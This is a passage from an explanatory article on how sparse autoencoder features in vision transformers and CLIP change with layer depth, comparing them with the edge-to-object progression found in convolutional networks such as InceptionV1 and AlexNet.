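# How sparse dictionary features change with depth in vision transformers and CLIP

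## What does a sparse dictionary on a vision transformer measure?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that recognises images by cutting them into square patches and processing the patches as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Since about 2020, ViTs have replaced many of the older convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Researchers know a fair amount about how convolutional networks work internally. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, for example, the early layers detect edges and textures and the late layers detect objects. Knowledge of ViTs is newer, and much of it comes from sparse dictionaries, which most papers call sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites the network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers then look at what each direction responds to. Any claim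 that ViTs also go from edges to objects depends heavily on what these dictionaries contain at each layer.

### One image through a ViT-B/16

*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer in several sizes. Dictionary studies often use ViT-B/16, where B stands for "Base" and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels.

The network cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 14 along each side. Each patch consists of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colour channels), which a learned linear map turns into a vector called the patch token. This vector also has 768 numbers, but that is a coincidence of this model size; the Large version uses vectors of 1,024. The network then puts one more vector, the CLS token, at the front of the sequence. It belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. Finally,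 the network adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 tokens, because nothing else marks where in the picture a patch came from. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that these embeddings hold no information about the two-dimensional layout when training begins, so the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

The 197 tokens now pass through 12 layers. Each layer has two steps. In the attention step, every token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. In the second step a small two-layer network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each token on its own. Both steps add their result to the token instead of replacing it:

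u = z + Attention(norm(z))

z_next = u + MLP(norm(u))

Here z is a token's vector on entering the layer and "norm" is a rescaling. Each layer only adds to the token's vector, so the vector acts as a running total across the layers, called the residual stream. After layer 12, a classifier takes the CLS token, which by then contains information from the whole image, and outputs a class.

Attention in a vision transformer is global from the first layer, so a patch at the left edge of an image can use information from one at the right edge, whereas an early convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. Since the architecture doesn't force early layers to be local, the network would have to learn any progression from edges to objects with depth.

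What a dictionary learns may also depend on the model's training objective, and three kinds of model recur in this literature. A supervised ViT learns to predict class labels that people have given to images; Dosovitskiy and colleagues used up to 303 million labelled images. OpenAI's CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images, so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. Meta trained DINOv2 on images alone. Roughly, one copy of the network learns to match the output of a second, slowly updated copy that receives a different crop of the same image. All three models have a stack of layers with a residual stream, so the same kind of dictionary can be used on each.

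### From neurons to features

After any layer, one can copy out the 197 vectors and inspect a single neuron, meaning one of the 768 coordinates. One way to interpret a neuron is to find the images on which it is highest and see what they have in common. This often fails in vision transformers because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron is high for several unrelated things. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), a study of supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, describes ViTs as more polysemantic than convolutional networks.

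The usual explanation is superposition. A network can use far more than 768 distinctions among patches, so it represents each one as a direction in the 768-dimensional space, a particular mixture of neurons, and the directions overlap. Only a few of the distinctions apply to any one patch, so the overlaps usually cause little interference. Superposition remains a hypothesis about trained networks, but if an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, one can try to recover that set.

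A TopK sparse autoencoder does this with two equations:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The vector x is one token's activation (768 numbers) and b is a learned offset. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each feature and is used to compute a score for each feature. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives z, the list of feature activations. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column for each feature, which is the feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds the results to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small across millions of tokens. The list z is much longer than x. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) uses 24,576 features for 768 neurons,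 32 times as many.

During training, a feature that is never among the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it stays unused. Many recipes therefore add a second, smaller loss that trains these "dead" features to reconstruct the error the other features leave.

TopK is one of two common ways to keep z sparse, as *SPG* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, sets out. The other, which Stevens and colleagues chose, passes the scores through a ReLU (negative values become zero) and adds a penalty to the loss:

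loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

‖z‖₁ is the L1 norm, which here is the sum of the activations, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. The experimenter fixes the number of active features in advance with TopK, whereas with L1 that number results from training.

Two metrics describe a trained dictionary. L0 is the average number of features active on one token, and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the share of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖² once the activations are centred on zero. Allowing more features per token improves reconstruction but makes the dictionary harder to interpret. Neither metric measures whether features correspond to edges, objects or other concepts a person would recognise, and the training objective doesn't either. It rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, in the hope that those features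 will also be meaningful.

### A worked example

Suppose a network had three neurons instead of 768, and a dictionary had learned five features for it. The feature names are invented. A patch showing part of a blue bird on a twig has activation x = (10, 5, 1). The offset b is zero and, for simplicity, each encoder row equals its feature's direction, so a feature's score is the dot product of that direction with x.

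| Feature | Direction | Score | Activation with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue plumage | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| thin branch | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| fur | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| lettering | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −5.2 | 0 |
| sky | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −2.2 | 0 |

The decoder adds 10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and 5 × (0.8, −0.6, 0), which gives x̂ = (10, 5, 0). This misses only the 1 in the third place of x, so the squared error is 1. The squared length of x is 126, so the FVU is 1/126, or 0.8%. L0 on this token is 2. With k = 1 the dictionary would keep only "blue plumage" and reconstruct (6, 8, 0), with an FVU of 21%. With k = 3 it would reconstruct x exactly, but a fur feature would be weakly active on a bird.

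The first neuron has a value of 10, with six units from the plumage and four from the branch. A patch with no bird and a "thin branch" activation of 12.5 would give the neuron the same value, since 12.5 × 0.8 = 10. The neuron's top images would therefore mix birds and bare twigs, while the dictionary represents them with separate features.

For the same vector, the L1 variant with λ = 2 minimises its loss with activations of 9 for plumage, 4 for the branch and 0 for everything else. L0 is again 2, but the penalty lowers each nonzero activation by one, which raises the FVU from 0.8% to 2.4%. Two dictionaries with the same L0 can therefore capture different amounts of the network's activity, so it is worth checking both L0 and FVU when comparing dictionaries.

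### How a feature gets a name

A dictionary feature comes with only an index, so a person or another model has to work out what it responds to. The standard procedure is to run a large image collection, usually ImageNet, through the network and the dictionary, record the feature's activation on every token, and select the images where it was highest. Someone then looks at perhaps a dozen of these and writes down what they share.

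Whole images are often not enough to interpret a feature. An early-layer feature may be active on only one of an image's 196 patches, and a grid of full images then looks random. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* therefore also shows annotators the highest-activating patches, cropped from their images, and the images' class labels. The labels help mostly in late layers, where features tend to correspond to classes.

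A name of this kind describes a feature's strongest activations on one collection of images. A feature that is strongest on dogs' noses may also be weakly active on many things that nobody looked at. Even a good name remains a guess about what the feature does in the network, and Stevens and colleagues argue for testing it by intervening. They change the feature's activation, decode the result, add back the reconstruction error so that nothing else is lost, and see how the model's output changes. Researchers call this steering. In the bird example, setting "blue plumage" to zero turns x from (10, 5, 1) into (4, −3, 1). If the name is right, the parts of the model that use this vector should become less likely to identify a blue bird. Most labels in the literature have not been tested this way.

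### One dictionary per layer

A dictionary learns to reconstruct vectors from one distribution. The residual stream has a different distribution after layer 10 than after layer 2, because eight more layers have added to it, so researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* follows a typical recipe. It collects all the tokens from each layer on ImageNet, tries a range of values for k and for the number of features, and keeps dictionaries whose FVU is below 0.15.

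When a separate dictionary is trained on each layer, feature 300 of the layer-2 dictionary and feature 300 of the layer-10 dictionary are unrelated. A statement such as "colour features become rarer with depth" therefore compares two populations of features, one from each dictionary, and does not follow a single feature through the network.

One could instead train a dictionary at one layer and apply it at every layer. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tried both this and training a separate dictionary at each layer. If a feature from layer 5 no longer tracks the same images when its encoder row is applied to layer 8, the feature may have disappeared, or the network may have rotated it into another direction or split it in two. With a separate dictionary at layer 8, one can look for the best match, but failing to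 find one may only mean that the second dictionary never learned the feature. Järve and colleagues score each feature both ways and take the higher value. They call what an SAE finds "candidate" features rather than the network's true units, since dictionaries can differ between training runs and can mix or split what a person would call one concept.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies a design that spans layers to ViTs. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder explains these outputs rather than the residual stream, and most of the evidence on depth comes from dictionaries trained on a single layer.

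Hugo Fry published one of the first sparse dictionaries for a vision transformer in 2024, at about the same time as independent work by Sukrut Rao and colleagues. He trained it on the CLS token of a large CLIP model and reported features for Italy, the First World War era and animals eating other animals. On average, 26 features were active per image, and 14% of the variance was unexplained. However, most of his features fell into a cluster that was active more or less at random. The top images for "Italy" included a surprising number of ambulances, which he attributed to the contents of ImageNet, and a photograph of a dog with a watermark from a website ending in ".it".

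Fry chose a late layer because he wanted abstract concepts, and most later work also looked only at late layers and showed a handful of striking examples. Late-layer features alone cannot reveal an order across depth. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* made the first large attempt to find one, by hand-labelling some 6,600 features across every layer of all three kinds of model.

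## What progression did convolutional networks show?

Researchers found a progression from edges to objects in convolutional networks by interpreting individual neurons, years before anyone trained a sparse dictionary on a vision transformer. A convolutional neuron's filter slides across the image, so its output maps where its pattern occurs. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), crowd workers described what each neuron responded to in two networks, one that classified objects and one that classified scenes such as kitchens and coasts. In both, the early layers had more neurons that responded to simple elements and colours, and the late layers had more that responded to objects and scenes.

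The most detailed account came from the Circuits project, in which Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI tried to explain InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. They published their results in the journal Distill, starting in 2020. In the introductory essay, *Zoom In*, they made three claims that they called speculative: networks contain meaningful detectors, the weights between these detectors form circuits a person can understand, and similar detectors and circuits recur across networks.

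### InceptionV1, layer by layer

The Circuits researchers sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families. For each neuron, they examined the photographs that excited it, artificial images optimised to excite it, and its strongest weights to adjacent layers.

Most neurons in the first layer, conv2d0, are Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors. A Gabor filter responds to an edge at one orientation, with the light and dark sides in fixed places. A colour-contrast detector responds where one colour meets a nearly complementary one, such as blue next to yellow.

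The second layer, conv2d1, combines first-layer outputs at a single position. Many of its neurons still detect edges, but they are less sensitive to the edge's exact position and to which side is darker. In the weights, Gabor filters almost always come in pairs, one the negative of the other. Suppose a filter gives +3 for an edge with light on the left and −3 for the same edge with light on the right. Its partner gives −3 for the first and +3 for the second. The network sets negative outputs to zero, so a neuron that adds the two gets 3 in either case.

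In the third layer, conv2d2, each neuron can combine neighbouring positions and so join short edges. About a quarter of the neurons detect lines. Others detect tiny curves and corners, and a large part of the layer detects various textures and colours.

The fourth layer, mixed3a, detects a wider range of features, including curves, triangles, small circles and eyes. The network builds the circle and eye detectors from earlier curve detectors. Some neurons detect the absence of colour. Almost all of their large weights are negative and come from colour neurons, so they are active only when those neurons are inactive. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less expected family, which responds where fine detail on one side meets smoother texture on the other.

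These detectors feed into the fifth layer, mixed3b, where boundary detectors combine changes in detail, colour and other cues to find where one object ends and another begins. The same layer has crude head detectors and detectors for parted fur, but also many simple colour neurons. Many of its neurons don't fit into any family. Some of these seem to be early forms of detectors for an animal's body part, but they also respond to many other things.

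The 2020 catalogue stops there, but an appendix to the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* shows artificial images for neurons in layers 3a (the same layer as mixed3a) to 5b. Layer 4a has neurons for dog eyes and bookshelves. Layer 4b has one for billiard balls and another for trees in front of sky. Layer 4c has many wheel detectors and a neuron for dogs on leashes, and 4d has neurons for dog snouts and snake heads. By 4e, many neurons distinguish particular animal species, but there are still detectors for complicated textures such as ice cream and cauliflower. Layer 5a has neurons for traffic lights and brass instruments.

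In this tour, some neurons from layer 4d onwards are polysemantic, such as one in 4e that responds to both sombreros and satellite dishes. In the final layer, 5b, the artificial images become "mostly nonsensical collages", and the neurons no longer seem to match meaningful ideas. The neuron-level evidence for a simple progression is therefore weakest in the last layer, where one would expect the clearest objects.

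The account is also qualitative. The Circuits researchers described their families as ad hoc and said they had spent only a few minutes on some neurons. For the later layers there are examples but no counts, so the examples don't show what share of layer 4c detects objects.

### Counting concepts by depth

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a way to label neurons automatically and count the labels. They assembled a dataset, Broden, in which people or software had marked 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. The concepts include 11 colours, 47 textures and several hundred objects. For each neuron, the method finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, enlarges its map to the size of the image and marks the region above that level. It then compares the marked region with each concept:

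IoU = (pixels in both the marked region and the concept) / (pixels in either)

IoU stands for "intersection over union", with both counted over the whole dataset. The neuron gets the label with the highest IoU if that value exceeds 0.04.

This threshold is low. Suppose a neuron's marked regions cover 300,000 pixels, dogs cover 500,000, and the two overlap on 40,000. The IoU is 40,000 / 760,000, or 5.3%, so the neuron could count as a dog detector even though 87% of its marked pixels lie outside dogs. Bau and colleagues report that moving the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

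Network Dissection assigned mostly colour and texture labels to units in the first two layers of AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, and more object and part labels to units in the fifth. This was true of both a version that classified objects and one that classified scenes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) extended the comparison to deeper networks, including GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and all of them had more object and scene detectors in higher layers.

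Exact numbers for every layer exist for human descriptions of the scene-classifying AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues took the descriptions that people had written for the 2014 study, asked raters whether each was valid, and sorted the valid ones by type:

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Neurons with a valid description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
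| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Object part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colour and texture account for 96% of the described neurons in conv1 and 18% in conv5, while parts, objects and scenes together go from 4% to 78%. Their share rises most between conv2 and conv3, from 21% to 55%. However, texture neurons become more numerous up to conv4, and conv5 still has 35 neurons for colour or texture. Each layer contains several kinds of detector, and the mixture changes with depth.

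The table isn't fully independent evidence, because it reuses the 2014 descriptions. The automatic labels are independent of those descriptions but less reliable in early layers. Raters approved 37% of the automatic labels in conv1 and 71% in conv5, compared with 82% and 91% of the human descriptions. Some errors make early layers look more advanced than they are. In the first layer of the object-classifying AlexNet, the method labelled one neuron "sky" where a person had written "blue". The Circuits researchers found a similar case in InceptionV1, where a neuron best matched cats but appeared to detect whiskers pointing left.

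*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) gives automatic counts of the distinct concepts that neurons matched in the late layers of VGG-16, a scene classifier with 13 convolutional layers. Neurons in the last layer, conv5_3, matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, those in conv5_1 matched 28 object classes, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The number of parts peaked at conv5_1, before the number of objects did, which fits the idea that the network recognises parts first. The network learned these objects even though its training labels named only scenes.

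### Why convolution favours this order

A neuron's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect its value. In a convolutional network the field starts small and grows with depth, and one can calculate it exactly. If a layer's filter is w positions wide, and neighbouring positions in the map it reads are s pixels apart in the original image, then

new field = old field + (w − 1) × s

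The stride is how many positions the filter moves at each step. After each layer, s gets multiplied by the stride.

The network in Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* takes images 224 pixels wide. Pooling steps between its early convolutions keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

| Step | Filter width | Stride | Receptive field (pixels) | Spacing afterwards (pixels) |
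|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 2 | 27 | 8 |
| Pooling | 3 | 2 | 43 | 16 |
| Layer 3 | 3 | 1 | 75 | 16 |
| Layer 4 | 3 | 1 | 107 | 16 |
| Layer 5 | 3 | 1 | 139 | 16 |

For layer 2, for instance, the field is 11 + (5 − 1) × 4 = 27 pixels.

In a photograph where a dog is 130 pixels wide and its eye is 20 pixels wide, a layer-1 neuron covers 7 by 7 pixels, or 0.1% of the image. Whatever its training, it can detect no more than an edge of the eyelid. A layer-2 neuron can cover the eye, a layer-3 neuron perhaps the head, and only a layer-5 neuron can cover the whole dog. A distant dog 25 pixels wide would fit inside a layer-2 neuron's receptive field, but the network would have only two convolutions to recognise it by that layer.

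Composition is the other part of the explanation. A circle detector combines the outputs of curve detectors, which in turn combine the outputs of edge detectors. Zhou and colleagues argue that deeper layers should have more capacity for visually complex concepts because each layer builds on the one before. Composition would also apply to a vision transformer, but the receptive-field limit would not, because attention is global.

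Neither reason guarantees that late layers detect objects. A neuron with a wide field can still respond to colour, as 12 neurons in AlexNet's conv5 do. Convolution prevents early layers from detecting large objects, but the training task affects how many object detectors appear in late layers. Bau and colleagues examined AlexNet-style networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving image puzzles or predicting the order of video frames, and found many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors in conv5. A network trained to colour greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. Zhou and colleagues, however, found many object detectors in a network trained to write image captions.

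### What dictionaries added

All these counts rest on the assumption that single neurons are the right thing to count. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating AlexNet's conv5 activations at random, which mixes the neurons but loses no information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a neuron fell by 80%. So the neurons of a convolutional network line up with human concepts much better than arbitrary directions do. But this doesn't show that single neurons are the best directions, and the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 suggested that some detectors were spread over several neurons.

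Curve detectors are neurons that respond to a curved line facing a particular way, and each covers a range of orientations. *Curve Detectors* studies them in InceptionV1 because curves are a modest step up from Gabor filters, which most researchers already accepted as real, and because artificial curves are easy to generate. The Circuits researchers showed the network curves at many orientations and radii and recorded each neuron's activation in standard deviations, so a large value means an unusually strong response. They plotted the results as radial tuning curves, in which the angle is the curve's orientation and the distance from the centre is the activation. A neuron that prefers one orientation appears as a lobe pointing that way. The lobes of the InceptionV1 neurons left gaps, so some orientations had no curve neuron.

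Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty on the same five early layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many features as the layers had neurons, with larger dictionaries for later layers. To avoid judging features only by their strongest examples, Gorton sampled images from ten levels of activation. Some of the curve features closely matched the known curve-detecting neurons, while others responded to orientations that fell between the ones those neurons detect.

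The dictionary split other neurons into simpler features. It decomposed one conv2d1 neuron, which the Circuits researchers had been unable to categorise, into brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and edge detectors. It separated a mixed3b neuron that responded to boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary feature and a fur-boundary feature.

A "double curve" neuron in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The dictionary represented it mainly with three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the dictionary and trained two more dictionaries with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty grew, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but the evidence comes from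 three dictionaries and one neuron.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and doesn't try to show systematically that the examples are typical. The report adds missing members to known feature families, but it doesn't count feature types per layer, so it doesn't measure how the mixture changes with depth. The dictionaries for mixed3a and mixed3b also cover only part of each layer. From mixed3a onwards, InceptionV1 runs convolutions of different widths in parallel branches and joins their outputs. Gorton first assumed that each feature would stay within one branch. A later dictionary on all of mixed3b suggested that many features spread across branches, although curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the branch with filters 5 positions wide.

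Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. The dictionaries cover whole layers and use TopK with 32 active features. In mixed4a, the 5-wide branch contributes most to features for complex geometric shapes. In mixed4b, the corresponding features respond to animals in a particular pose or on one side of the picture. Mixed4c has a mixture of poses and more general animal features, and mixed4d and mixed4e have features for particular dog breeds. Bozoukov also traces a circuit in which features for animals facing left and animals facing right feed an animal-face feature in mixed4c, which in turn feeds features for white fluffy fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. Features become more specific with depth, as the older account would predict, but the evidence is one circuit and a set of chosen examples,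 most of them from a single branch.

Neither study covers InceptionV1 from its first layer to its last, but Gorton's preliminary dictionaries on mixed4e and mixed5b reach the final layer, so the two researchers together cover most of the network. Their results can't be combined into a depth profile because the dictionaries differ in training method, size and coverage. Gorton used L1 and Bozoukov used TopK, and some dictionaries cover one branch while others cover a whole layer. Both researchers also favoured positions with large activations in training, so features for plain backgrounds may be under-represented. The quantitative profile for convolutional networks still comes from neurons in AlexNet and VGG-16, so comparing it with dictionary features in a vision transformer changes both the unit of analysis and the architecture.

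## Does labelling features at every layer show the progression?

The most direct way to look for a progression is to label features from each layer's dictionary by what they respond to, then count the features with each label. The largest study of this kind, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Yonsei University, NeurIPS 2025), found a general progression from colours and lines in early layers to objects and other high-level concepts in late ones. Three smaller projects have compared dictionaries from several layers of CLIP, though none set out to answer this question.

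### Eleven layers of three models

The team studied a supervised ViT-B/16, the CLIP encoder of the same size, and a DINOv2 ViT-B/14, which has patches 14 pixels wide and a few extra tokens that belong to no patch. They kept only TopK dictionaries with an FVU below 0.15, so differences between two layers are unlikely to come from much worse reconstruction at one of them.

The team then labelled 200 features per layer in each of the three models. The total of 6,600 features implies eleven layers per model, but a ViT-B has twelve. The features in the paper run from layer 0 to layer 10, which the team calls the final layer, so "all layers" appears to mean every layer except the twelfth.

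Two hundred features are also a small part of a dictionary. One feature from layer 8 of the supervised ViT is numbered 3063, so that dictionary has more than 3,000 features, and the team labelled less than 7% of them.

### Reading a feature from one patch

The cropped patches in the team's displays matter most in early layers, where a feature may be active on a single patch. For example, one feature in layer 0 of the supervised ViT detects L-shaped corners. Its top images might show a window, a book cover and a circuit board, and someone who saw only the whole images would be unlikely to notice the small corner in each. When the most active patches are cropped out and placed side by side, they all show the same L.

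The crops also help explain when the detector fails. It is active when the corner lies inside one patch and inactive when the patch grid splits the same corner. On whole images, those failures would look random.

The team took the idea from language model research, where displays highlight the single word or word fragment that activates a feature. Using cropped patches, the team found consistent meanings in early features that had looked uninterpretable.

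For late layers, the display adds class labels and the logit lens, which passes an internal vector directly through the model's output layer to see which classes score highest. If a late feature's top images are all labelled "tabby cat" and its direction also scores highly for that class, an annotator can name it quickly. The team notes that some features are still hard to describe in words even when the top patches show a clear pattern.

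### Eleven categories

People can describe the same feature differently, so the team wrote definitions for eleven categories and assigned each feature to one of them:

| Category | What the annotator sees |
|---|---|
| Line | A straight or curved line within a patch |
| Shape | A distinct geometric shape, such as a circle or rectangle |
| Colour | A consistent colour, an abrupt change of colour, or something else to do with colour |
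| Texture | A recurring texture or repeated pattern |
| Positional | A fixed place in the image, whatever the image shows |
| Background | Everything except the main object |
| Object | A concrete thing, such as sky, ground, a dog or a dog's nose |
| Semantic | A consistent high-level concept that may be hard to put into one word |
| Miscellaneous | A clear visual similarity that fits no other category |
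| Polysemantic | Several distinct groups of patches or images |
| Uninterpretable | Nothing in common |

The study's "Object" category covers a dog, a dog's nose and the sky, so the labels can't show whether parts appear in earlier layers than whole objects. The study has no category for scenes, so a feature for kitchens would probably go under "Semantic". Zhou and colleagues counted parts, objects and scenes separately in AlexNet, so comparing the two sets of results requires merging several of their categories.

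Some boundaries between the labels are also uncertain. The team describes a feature in layer 5 that is active on the foreheads of many kinds of animal. It resembles the dog's nose given as an example of "Object", but it also fits the definition of "Semantic". A feature for fur could be a texture or part of an animal. Confusing "Object" with "Semantic" would have little effect on the main result, since both are high-level, but confusing "Texture" with "Object" would move a feature from one end of the progression to the other.

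Team members repeatedly checked one another's labels to reduce errors, and they acknowledge that the labelling is still subjective. Cross-checking makes labels more consistent, but it can't remove an expectation that all the annotators share, and anyone who knows the work on convolutional networks expects colours in early layers and objects in late ones. The team describes its rating experiment as blind but doesn't describe the labelling that way.

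### What the shares can show

The team plotted the share of features in each category at each layer. In the supervised ViT, low-level features such as colour appear mainly in the early layers, and high-level features such as objects become more prominent later. The charts for CLIP and DINOv2 show similar patterns. However, the paper gives no percentages, so it has no equivalent of the layer-by-layer counts for AlexNet.

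The sample size limits how precisely one can locate a change in depth. If half the features in a layer are object features and the team picked its 200 at random, the measured share would usually fall between 43% and 57%. The shares in two neighbouring layers would have to differ by about 10 percentage points before one could be confident that the difference was real. A rise over many layers is much stronger evidence than a jump between two, and the team claims only a general trend.

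A category's share of the labelled features can also differ from its share of the features active on a typical token. Suppose 20 of the 200 labelled features respond to colour, each active on 5% of tokens, and 120 respond to objects, each active on 0.1%. The chart would show six times as many object features as colour features, but an average token would have 1.0 active colour features (20 × 5%) and only 0.12 active object features (120 × 0.1%).

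### Which layers are easiest to interpret?

A label is only useful if the feature has a recognisable meaning, which the team tested in a separate experiment. For each layer, it drew 640 displays at random from a mixture of dictionary features and raw neurons. Raters who didn't know which they were looking at judged whether each display was interpretable, answering "yes" (1 point), "maybe" (half a point) or "no" (0 points), and gave a brief explanation.

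The researchers rated displays themselves. Because their familiarity with the field might have biased their ratings, they also had 16 undergraduate and graduate students with no special knowledge of it follow the same procedure. Both groups found features significantly more interpretable than neurons at every layer.

The scores also varied with depth, with features in the early and late layers generally easier to interpret than those in the middle. The team attributes this to the kind of concept that middle layers represent, such as the narrow space between two objects, or geometric constructs like vanishing points, where parallel lines in a photograph seem to meet. A person can recognise these concepts but needs considerable effort to find them. The team adds that researchers have seen something similar in language models.

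Another possible explanation is that the display is less useful for middle-layer features, since the cropped patches help most with early features and the class labels help most with late ones. For example, a feature for the space between two objects involves more than one patch and has no class of its own.

The average score can't distinguish between these explanations. A layer where every feature is a "maybe" scores 0.5, and so does a layer where half the features are clear and half are meaningless. If raters hesitated over real but difficult concepts, the dip mostly reflects the raters. If they found no concept, the dip suggests that the middle dictionaries contain more features without a clear meaning.

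The dip also limits how much labelling can show about the progression, because any change from low-level to high-level features has to pass through the middle layers, where people find features hardest to interpret. The evidence about the early and late layers is therefore stronger than the evidence about where the change happens.

### A test that uses a model as the judge

A measure of interpretability doesn't have to be yes or no. In *CLIP ViT L scope*, Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal released dictionaries for eight of the 24 layers of a larger encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14. Each dictionary has 65,536 features, and they trained it on 1.2 billion tokens from 4.5 million images, using TopK with 32 active features.

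They evaluated the dictionaries with a sorting test that Anthropic introduced for language models. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, saw two grids, each containing the nine images that most activated one feature. It also saw another image that activated only one of the two features, and had to choose the matching grid. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A high score means that a feature's top images are enough to predict which other images will activate it.

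For each layer, Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal ran 500,000 images through the model and recorded the first 2,048 features on the CLS token. They kept features that were active on at least ten images, took the first 100 of these and tested 500 random pairs.

| Layer | Share of the 2,048 features active on at least ten images | Sorting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | not tested |
| 5 | 0.3% | not tested |
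| 8 | 1.1% | not tested |
| 11 | 4.2% | 73% |
| 14 | 7.9% | 74% |
| 17 | 14.8% | 87% |
| 20 | 20.4% | 91% |
| 22 | 15.9% | 86% |

The three earliest layers have no score because too few features were active on the CLS token, only two in layer 2. This is little evidence about the patch tokens, where most early features would be active. The score for layer 11 is also doubtful, since 4.2% of 2,048 is about 85 features and the method requires 100.

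With 500 pairs, chance could move each score by two to four percentage points in either direction, and probably by more, because the pairs reuse the same 100 features. The 13-point increase between layers 14 and 17 is well outside that range. The difference between layers 20 and 22 is less certain. In *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, a post about the release, the developers call layer 20 the most monosemantic but warn that they haven't demonstrated anything rigorously.

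These scores agree with the Yonsei result that features around the middle of the network are harder to interpret than late ones. They can't test the other half of that result because there are no scores for early layers. They also don't show what type each feature is, because GPT-4o matched images without naming what they had in common. The model card shows three hand-picked features for each layer but doesn't sort them by type.

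### Two comparisons by eye

Two other projects do describe the type of feature at different depths, based on a few examples. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied what changes inside CLIP when researchers adapt it to a new task. They trained a dictionary, PatchSAE, on all the tokens of a ViT-B/16, using the L1 penalty. Most of their work concerns layer 11 of 12, but an appendix compares it with layers 2, 5 and 8.

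This comparison covers the three most active features in each of layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 for one patch in a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. The layer 2 features were less interpretable than those in deeper layers and were active only around that patch. In layers 5 and 8, the features responded to the bridge's triangular shape, and in layer 11 they represented the bridge itself.

The result for layer 2 seems to contradict the Yonsei ratings, in which early layers were among the easiest to interpret. The difference may come from how the two groups chose their example images. Lim and colleagues ranked images by a feature's average activation over all patches. Suppose a corner feature has an activation of 10 on one patch of image A and 0.5 on 30 patches of image B. Averaged over 196 patches, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.08, so B would rank higher even though A contains a far clearer corner.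 Inactive patches are masked out in the PatchSAE comparison images, which helps, but the method still favours images where the activation is widespread.

The dictionaries also differ in sparsity. With the same L1 penalty, an average of 243 features were active per token in layer 2, 299 in layer 5, 182 in layer 8 and 149 in layer 11. The top three features therefore make up 2% of the active ones in layer 11 but only 1% in layer 5. An object feature could have ranked tenth in layer 5 and been left out of this comparison.

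Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VisualScratchpad*, studied a larger CLIP encoder, a ViT-L with 24 layers, while building a tool for finding why models that answer questions about images make mistakes. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on layers 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22, counting from 0, and displayed example features from each.

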